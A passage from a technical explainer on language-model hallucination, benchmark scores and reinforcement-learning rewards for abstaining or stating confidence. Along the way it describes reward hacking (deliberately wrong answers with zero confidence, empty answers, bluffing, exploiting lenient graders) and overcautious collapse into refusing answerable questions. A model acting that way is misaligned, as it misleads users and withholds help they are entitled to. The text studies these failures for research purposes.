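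The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a clearer case of a model answering more readily. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is 1.8 more correct answers per hundred questions and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score (correct minus wrong) did not change. A user who gave errors more weight than correct answers would prefer the older model. If three points were deducted for each error, Fable 5 would score about −0.6 and Fable 5.1 about −4.2.

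Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points from Opus 4.8, to 50%, though its result on the test improved by 7 points. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, Opus 5 at maximum effort had an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which implies a hallucination rate of about 62%. The Decoder's lower figure may come from a different effort setting.

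OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by 4 points. At 60% accuracy, a drop of that size would mean about 16 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. At high effort, Astra was less accurate than Fable 5.1, but its net score was one point higher, at 44.

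Google's models now guess less. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a net score of 33 and an accuracy of at most about 56%, so its hallucination rate was at most about 55%, down from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 has since reached 4% on the revised test. In about a year, Google went from some of the highest hallucination rates to the lowest, while the best model from the developer that previously had the lowest rates now guesses on most of what it does not know. If greater capability forced models to guess more, all three developers' rates should have moved in the same direction.

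### Comparing the old test with the new one

Fable 5.2's net score of 67 is 24 points above Fable 5.1's, but the two models answered different sets of questions. For version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published with the original, along with others that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000.

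Most models score lower on the new version, so the change in questions is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's higher score. But the size of the improvement can't be calculated from the two scores, because they come from different sets of questions. The same applies to Gemini 4's 4%, although a drop from 88% is hard to attribute to the questions alone.

Changes in grading can also shift results. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its tests, and scores rose slightly on the evaluations it updated. A difference of a point or two between models tested months apart is therefore weak evidence of progress.

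The new public questions seem representative of the private ones. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the two sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points. Outside researchers can therefore use the public set to study a model's individual errors, at least until developers start training on it.

### When another model answers

The Fable results include some answers from an older Claude model, because Anthropic's safety system blocks some requests and Artificial Analysis used a fallback that sends them to that model. In the Fable 5 test, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. Fable's accuracy and hallucination rate therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's knowledge and tendency to guess.

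The results could change considerably without the fallback. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. When Vals AI counted the blocked questions as failures, the model's score fell to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th.

Counting blocked questions as abstentions on AA-Omniscience would cause the opposite problem. Refusing to discuss a dangerous pathogen would lower the hallucination rate as much as admitting ignorance, so a stricter safety filter could make a model look better at recognising what it does not know.

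### What effort settings can add

A leaderboard cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training, because its models also differ in size, data and honesty training. The test settings differ too, since Artificial Analysis normally runs non-reasoning models at a temperature of 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable, and reasoning models at 0.6, which adds some randomness. A clean test would compare versions of the same model from just before and just after reasoning training, but developers rarely release both.

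Comparing effort settings removes most of these differences, because the trained model stays the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. For Fable 5.2, the figures from Artificial Analysis are:

| Effort | Correct | Net score | Wrong (implied) | Hallucination rate (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 59% |
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

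More reasoning produced slightly more correct answers and no sign of extra guessing, but the differences are small. With 3,000 questions and one run, the standard error on an accuracy of 79% is about 0.7 points, and rounding adds uncertainty to the implied figures. Other models' scores were similarly stable on the original questions. Opus 5's net score was 35 at extra-high effort and 37 at maximum, while Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard put GPT-6 Astra at 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high.

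These comparisons cover only the higher effort settings. Fable 5.1 has five settings, and Artificial Analysis found that the highest used 11 times as many output tokens as the lowest across its tests. Guessing could change at lower settings, or when a model goes from no reasoning to some. Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft results fit that possibility, but in HalluHard, adding some reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions, so introducing reasoning does not always have the same effect.

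Comparing effort settings also reveals little about how reasoning training changed the model. If that training taught a model to answer every question, the model could do so at every setting. Its hallucination rate would then look flat across the settings, as it does for Fable 5.2, even if the training had raised it a great deal.

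## What happens when "I don't know" earns a reward?

A ternary reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, so abstaining scores better than being wrong. Ideally, a model trained this way would answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ) and abstain otherwise. In some experiments, models come close to this. In others, they abstain on almost every question, including ones they can answer, or never learn to abstain.

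### One update under a ternary reward

Take the same eight responses as in the earlier example of a binary reward: two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. With λ = 1, the mean reward is −0.25. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Responses | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +1.25 | +2.5 |
| 4 wrong | −1 | −0.75 | −3.0 |
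| 2 abstentions | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

Under the binary reward, the six attempts had a total advantage of +0.5 and the two abstentions had −0.5. Now the attempts have −0.5 and the abstentions +0.5, so the update favours abstaining. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is minus the group's mean reward, which is positive whenever

number of correct answers < λ × number of wrong answers

This is Chow's rule applied to a few samples. If four of the six attempts had been correct, each abstention would have had an advantage of −0.25, and the same reward would have discouraged abstaining.

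The ternary reward also provides a training signal from groups without a correct answer. For a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, a binary reward provides no training signal, but the ternary reward with λ = 1 gives each abstention an advantage of +0.75. The model can therefore learn to abstain on questions it never answers correctly, provided it already abstains on them sometimes.

### TruthRL: a penalty of one

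Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two rewards by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. Llama's averages were:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Correct, from memory | Wrong, from memory |
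|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Ternary reward, λ = 1 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

When given documents, the model trained with the ternary reward gave about 8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the model trained with the binary reward, and 29 fewer wrong ones. When answering from memory, it gave 6 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones. It also abstained selectively, declining to answer 84.5% of a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The binary-reward model gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

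Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.5 or 0.5, which moves the answering threshold from 50% to 25% or 75%. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions at −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at 0.5. They recommend 0 because it gave the highest net score. But the net score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. If the test had given half a point for each abstention, the model trained with 0.5 would have scored 51.6, against 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

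### Reinforced Hesitation: a different model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call their version of this training Reinforced Hesitation. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle gives statements from five to seven characters, and the model has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave. They gave each copy a different penalty for wrong answers, from 0 to 20, and kept the other settings nearly identical.

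The copy trained with λ = 0 solved 83.7% of the test puzzles and got about 16% wrong. The λ = 1 copy solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, leaving about 3% wrong. The λ = 5 copy solved 65.9% and got only about 0.6% wrong. Each copy with fewer errors also solved fewer puzzles, so the best choice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point, the λ = 5 copy outscores the λ = 0 copy once the penalty for each error exceeds about 1.2 points.

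Models trained with penalties of λ = 1, 2 and 5 abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. The λ = 10 model was much less stable, abstaining on 90% of puzzles about 80 steps into training but 40% by step 300. The λ = 20 model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. Even with 20 points deducted for each error, it scored lower than the λ = 10 model, with 0 points per hundred puzzles compared with about 56.

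The length limit probably contributed to this early caution. At the start of training, about 40% of replies ran past the limit of 4,096 tokens, and each lost 1.5λ points instead of λ. Saying "I don't know" after a short attempt was a reliable way to avoid the extra penalty.

### The same rewards in two models

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and the reward for abstaining varied. The last two columns give the percentages correct, wrong and abstained.

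| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The models' accuracy before training helps explain the difference. Granite was right on 48% of the questions it chose to answer, and Qwen on 71%. Granite started just below the 50% threshold and well below the 65% one, and stopped answering most or all questions at those settings, while Qwen started above all four thresholds and kept answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance cannot explain a rise in abstention from 7% to 78%.

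Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended competition mathematics. It almost never abstained before training, so the reward had nothing to reinforce, and it still never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25 for doing so. Jha and colleagues then added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, using examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. The resulting model abstained on 39% of problems, but it was right on only 57% of those it attempted, while the version that never abstained was right on 66% of all problems. Random replacement teaches a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, though the comparison is rough because the two runs used different rewards for abstaining.

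### Why the result can be all or nothing

Chow's rule applies to each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for every question, so training it to abstain on one can make it abstain on others. *Honesty Is a Race* analyses this effect in GRPO without division by the standard deviation. On average, a question pushes the model towards answering by

push = (n − 1) × h(1 − h) × [p(1 + λ) − λ]

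where n is the number of responses in the group, h is the model's probability of attempting an answer and p is the chance that an attempt is correct. The part in square brackets is the expected gain from answering instead of abstaining. The factor h(1 − h) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always makes the same choice. If updates on different questions affect the model in similar ways, these pushes add up, and the total moves the model towards answering or abstaining across the board.

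One experiment tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Before training, 70.1% of the model's attempts were correct, so the critical penalty for a wrong answer, at which answering and abstaining earn the same on average, was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. Training then ran for 100 steps at penalties below and above this value.

| Error penalty λ | Multiple of the critical penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstained on test problems |
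|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight samples before training. The reward formula may explain this. With λ = 9.38, answering a problem the model always solves gains 1 point over abstaining, while answering one it solves half the time loses about 4.2 points on average. If the effects of training on each problem spread equally to the others, one doubtful problem can cancel out four that the model always solves. At the lower penalties, the model made the opposite mistake and kept answering most of the problems on which abstaining would have scored higher on average.

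Although the penalty of 2.93 was above the critical value, the model kept answering because training raised the accuracy of its attempts past the required 75% within 40 steps. At a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, and the model had almost stopped answering by step 80. The paper's title refers to this race between rising accuracy and disappearing attempts. The same race could explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 10 model was only temporarily cautious.

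### Why the anchor to the starting model fails

GRPO usually includes a penalty, or anchor, that discourages drifting from a reference model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this anchor can fail to prevent a collapse into abstention. The proof concerns a simplified model that decides whether to answer using a few adjustable numbers.

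The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, so the model's overall accuracy is below the answering threshold.
- The decisions on different questions depend on a shared signal with a limited range.
- The model can choose to abstain during training.

Within the class of models analysed, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, a model that could adjust its decision on each question independently would end up close to Chow's rule.

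To see what happens to the anchor, let a be the probability of answering a question and v = ln[a/(1 − a)] the log-odds of answering. The log-odds started at v₀, and β is the strength of the anchor. Training changes v in proportion to

a(1 − a) × [p(1 + λ) − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The last term pulls the model back towards its starting point, and it grows as the model moves away. But the factor a(1 − a) multiplies everything, and it shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. For a model that started by answering 88% of the time:

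| Probability of answering | a(1 − a) | Distance from the start, v₀ − v | Pull back towards the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50β |
| 10% | 0.09 | 4.2 | 0.38β |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 8.9 | 0.009β |

When the model has a 0.1% chance of answering, it is more than four times as far from its starting point as at 50%, but the pull back toward it is over 50 times weaker. The reward's effect has also weakened, so even a question the model could answer correctly does little to make it start answering again. Recovery is possible but can take an extremely long time. Measuring the drift in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the current one, would keep the pull from vanishing, but standard training doesn't do this.

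The reward curve can also hide the problem. If a model answers every question and its penalties for wrong answers outweigh its rewards for correct ones, its average reward is negative. As the model stops answering, that average rises towards zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

### How normalisation can erase the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem when answers become rare. Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer has an advantage of

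(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

When a group contains a single answer, the penalty λ cancels out, so an error counts the same whether λ is 1 or 100. If that answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65. Answering therefore has a positive expected advantage whenever the model is right more than half the time, whatever threshold the developer intended, such as 82% for λ = 4.5.

The shift applies only when most groups contain at most one answer. When answers are common, the average update still points in the direction the chosen penalty implies. On a question with a 70% chance of success and λ = 4.5, training therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. Che and colleagues show that the probability of answering such a question settles at roughly one divided by the group size, so the model's caution depends on the group size when it should depend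 on λ.

This shift does not affect TruthRL, because with λ = 1 the intended threshold is already 50%. TruthRL's training questions may also have been easy enough, with documents, that answering all of them did not lose points. Che and colleagues give both as reasons why Wei and colleagues saw no collapse.

### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues then trained complete language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, on factual questions. They used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation and chose a mix of questions on which answering every question would lose points. The model's first token had to be either "answer" or "refuse", so they could read the exact probability that it would answer.

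The researchers followed 500 test questions that the smaller model could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the difficult training questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor. The median stayed at 1.000, so training on questions the model could not answer had caused the refusals.

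The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65. This was a single run, so the timing of the recovery is uncertain.

These results support the proposed mechanism, but the proof does not cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same weights to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The evidence for the erased penalty is narrower still, as it comes from calculations and from training a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen model. Che and colleagues did not test models that reason before deciding whether to abstain. The GSM8K experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* did let the model reason first, and the model still stopped answering at the highest penalty.

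### Rewards that depend on the question

Early in training, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. If abstaining earns a fixed reward, all of these groups push the model towards abstaining. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on factual questions, most of the groups that affected abstention were of this kind. With λ = 1 and small batches of 64, Llama soon abstained on every question and stopped learning, because identical rewards produce no update.

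The KARL method sets rewards according to whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is correct, a correct answer earns 1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. In the group of two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, each abstention now has an advantage of −0.5, the same as a wrong answer.

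KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this reward and half use a binary one, which lets the model improve its answers without losing the ability to abstain. In the second, all the questions use KARL's reward. The results on Natural Questions were:

| Model and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary (λ = 1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
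| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary (λ = 1) | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

KARL answered far more questions than the ternary reward, but with Qwen the extra errors outnumbered the extra correct answers, so the net score was lower. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models using a reliability score from *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024). A model that answers every question gets a reliability score equal to its accuracy, with no deduction for errors, so this score favors guessing more than the net score does.

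The KARL paper also describes the method as preserving accuracy, which is true relative to the original models. But Llama trained with the binary reward answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, 13.6 points more than Llama trained with KARL. If the KARL version could have learned the same answers, about a third of its abstentions replaced correct answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside the training data, KARL made Llama abstain on 11.3% of questions and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. The ternary reward raised abstention to 28.1% and lowered accuracy by 10.9 points.

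KARL also has no setting for how harmful an error would be. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly will get at least one correct answer in 83% of groups of eight attempts. KARL treats the question as answerable in each of those groups, so it can encourage answers that are usually wrong, which might be acceptable in a trivia game but not in a pharmacy.

Wei and colleagues tried a version with categories fixed before training. They sampled 256 responses to each question and rewarded abstention on questions where none was correct. Adding this to their ternary reward lowered Llama's average net score from 25.6 to 23.2, probably because the categories became outdated as the model learned.

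TIAR (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also bases the reward for abstaining on the model's accuracy across its samples, but adds it to the advantage after normalisation, according to *Honesty Is a Race*. This keeps the bonus from changing the advantages of the other responses. In the original group of eight, adding 0.5 to the reward for each abstention before normalisation would raise the mean by 0.125 and lower each correct answer's advantage from 1.25 to 1.125. Che and colleagues report that TIAR reduces hallucination without making the model refuse more and more questions. Like TruthRL, TIAR uses λ = 1, so this result does not show that the method would work with a harsher penalty.

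### Rewarding a reason for abstaining

*Abstain-R1* addresses questions with missing information. It rewards the model for clarification as well as abstention, so the model has to name what is missing. For the pharmacist's question, it would have to point out that the record does not give the child's weight.

Rewarding a model for identifying what information a question lacks should discourage blanket abstention, because a stock "I don't know" does not identify what is missing. But grading is harder. A program can recognise a fixed phrase, but deciding whether an explanation names the right missing fact requires a judgement about meaning, and a model could learn to exploit a lenient grader. The reward also does not suit questions where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. For example, if a model has never learned the maximum dose of a rare drug, it cannot name anything missing from a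 question about that dose.

### Starting with a mild penalty

Another remedy is to penalize errors heavily only once the model is accurate enough. *Honesty Is a Race* tests such a schedule on a logic task in which a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. By design, the model earns a fixed reward for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof. It earns a reward for claiming that the conclusion does not follow only if it also lists everything that does follow and a program accepts the list. The unproved claim is therefore the safe option, like "I don't know" under a ternary reward, except that it is a bluff when the conclusion is false.

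The researchers set the rewards so that an honest attempt initially earned 8% less on average than a bluff. In three runs that started with these rewards, the share of honest verdicts fell to 4–15% before ending at 20–47%. The researchers then tried training the model first with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate on honest attempts from 66% to 77%. After they switched to the harsher rewards, the share of honest verdicts stayed at or above 67% in all three runs and ended at 78–82%.

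A control experiment shows that this improvement matters. It replaced the checker with one that rewarded honest attempts at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but getting better did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs where bluffing initially earned more, five of the runs with the original checker stayed honest, while all nine with random rewards ended up bluffing.

For abstention, the equivalent schedule would start with a small λ and raise it once the model's accuracy when answering exceeds the new threshold. The GSM8K model, for example, could move to a penalty of 2.93 once more than 75% of its attempts were correct. The researchers did not test this schedule with "I don't know", and the first stage could eliminate abstention entirely. The Llama model that Gao and colleagues trained first with a purely binary reward never abstained again. The small-λ stage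 therefore has to leave some abstentions for the later penalty to reinforce.

Making the first stage too generous can also cause harm. In a related test on computer programs, a reward of three times the break-even amount for finding a bug led two models to stop recognising about half of the correct programs as correct. A mild penalty for errors could similarly teach a model to answer unanswerable questions if the training data included them.

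### Leaving abstention until after training

Che and colleagues propose removing the choice to abstain from training altogether. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, c, and the developer later withholds answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The reward is

α × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (outcome − c)²

The last part turns the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 or 0, into a reward that is highest on average when the model reports its true chance of being right. Because the model always reports a confidence, it cannot get stuck never answering and therefore never learning.

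The weight α has to be greater than 1. At α = 0, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence earns 0.76 on average, but it could earn 1 by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. At α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.56 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 1.

In the experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% as its accuracy and calibration improved. It still abstained much more than it needed to, because its confidence was often too low even though it could answer more than 90% of the easier questions correctly. The larger model did much better in a single run, reaching 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence values came from a small component that read the model's internal state before it answered, so the experiments did not test whether the models could learn to state their confidence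 in words.

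## Can a model be trained to report its confidence without losing accuracy?

In principle, it can. A single reward can be designed so that a model scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. In experiments, training with such rewards has reduced accuracy by between zero and about seven percentage points, and the stated confidence is much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question.

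Che and colleagues' repair for the collapse into abstention took confidence from a small component inside the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state it in the text. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what could be wrong with it and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

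reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted part is the Brier score of that one answer. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

### Why honest confidence pays

Suppose the model's answer has probability p of being correct. Its average reward is

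p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability, which scores p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. With confidence reported truthfully, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance scores 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

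The correctness part of the reward is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, the model learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

The derivation identifies the best possible behaviour but does not guarantee that training will reach it. RLCR's incentive to be correct also grows with the model's stated confidence q. A correct answer earns 2q more than a wrong one at the same confidence, which is 1.8 points at 90% but only 0.2 at 10%, whereas under a binary reward the difference is always 1. RLCR therefore provides little incentive to improve on questions where the model's confidence is low. Doubling the weight on correctness, as Che and colleagues did, raises the difference to 1 + 2q.

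### Why a logarithmic score can fail

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so honest confidence is the best report for a given answer. If it replaces the Brier score in the reward, a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). Honest reporting (q = p) then earns an average of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Average reward, Brier score | Average reward, logarithmic score |
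|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | +0.57 |

If the reward combines correctness with a logarithmic penalty on stated confidence, a model that attempts an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and reports that confidence, earns about −0.31 on average. It would earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. An attempt earns more than that only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. Multiplying the reward for correctness by five lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite weight removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

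Damani and colleagues built a task to provoke this failure. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer almost every time and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

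The failure did not appear on ordinary questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the logarithmic version was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. HotpotQA may contain fewer questions on which giving up is the better strategy.

### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both, one or neither of the two relevant ones, to vary the degree of uncertainty. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

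| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

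RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the unfamiliar datasets. It also improved AUROC, which means its confidence scores better separated correct answers from incorrect ones and were not just lower on average. The second model did nearly as well on HotpotQA but transferred less well, and using it requires running two large models.

The model trained with a binary reward had not been trained to state its confidence, so Damani and colleagues obtained a number by adding a sentence to its finished response. To check whether this lack of training explained its worse calibration, they gave it RLCR's instructions to analyse its uncertainty, but its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still only 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came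 from RLCR's reward.

In mathematics, RLCR lowered expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with an accuracy of 72.7% compared with 72.9% for the binary reward. Fine-tuning the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty before RLCR improved its calibration further, but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so much of the loss came from formatting errors.

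### Do accuracy and calibration pull in different directions?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards like RLCR's run into a conflict. Suppose a model is overconfident on a question, and its correct responses are more confident than its wrong ones. An update that makes correct responses more common also raises average confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower it. In their proof, the overlap between the two updates is

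overlap = −(growth of the calibration loss with confidence) × (covariance of correctness and confidence)

Under those two assumptions both factors are positive, so the overlap is negative and the updates oppose each other.

The proof also treats accuracy as fixed when it works out the calibration update. Suppose a model is 90% confident in the half of its responses that are correct and 80% confident in the half that are wrong. Its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% and these confidence levels stay the same, average confidence rises to 86%. The gap has shrunk to 26 points, but measured against the old accuracy it has grown to 36, and that increase is the conflict in the proof.

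When a model replaces wrong responses with correct ones, and its confidence in each kind stays the same, its average confidence can't rise faster than its accuracy. So if the calibration loss is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, and training can change accuracy, an overconfident model improves in both calibration and accuracy.

Ma and colleagues' result is thus compatible with RLCR's derivation. Their proof concerns the direction of an update under particular assumptions, while the derivation shows where the combined reward is highest. The parts of a reward can conflict even when their sum has the right maximum. For example, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, has an average correctness reward of 0.30 and an average Brier penalty of 0.21. A surely wrong answer given with zero confidence has no penalty, but it has no correctness reward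 either, so its total is 0, compared with an average of 0.09 for the honest answer.

RLCR still has a practical problem because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. A wrong response at 50% confidence gets a reward of −0.25, a wrong response at 10% gets −0.01, and a correct response at 10% gets 0.19. The gap between the two wrong responses (0.24) is larger than the gap between the correct and wrong responses at 10% (0.20). RLCR therefore gives the reasoning that led to the wrong answer at 10% much of the credit for the response's low confidence.

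### How DCPO separates the signals

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), scores two parts of a response separately: the reasoning and answer, and the confidence that follows. The first part receives a binary reward. The second is rewarded for being close to a target, which is the average of the response's outcome and the accuracy of its group. If two of eight responses are correct, the group's accuracy is 25%, so the target is 62.5% for a correct response and 12.5% for a wrong one. DCPO computes an advantage for each part and applies it only to that part's tokens.

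The group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than a single outcome, which can only be 0 or 1. But the confidence reward uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule when the target varies. If the model can't tell which of the eight responses are correct, it earns the most reward on average by reporting 12.5%, the more common target, even though each response has a 25% chance of being correct. Ma and colleagues prove that DCPO's confidence matches accuracy, but their theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

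The method nevertheless worked well in their tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its thinking mode off and averaged the results over five sets of competition-style problems.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Binary reward, confidence stated in the response | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |
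| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR is nearly four points less accurate than the binary-reward model under that model's usual prompt, but only one point less accurate when the prompt also asks for confidence. DCPO avoided both losses. Removing DCPO's separate updates lowered its accuracy and doubled its calibration error, which supports the idea that mixing the signals causes harm, even though the proof has limits.

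Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler form of separation. They finished training with the binary reward, then trained only the analysis and confidence with the Brier score. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53, far below RLCR's 0.69. Separation may have worked better in DCPO because it trains both parts together, so the confidence can adapt as the answers improve.

### Choosing the risk level afterwards

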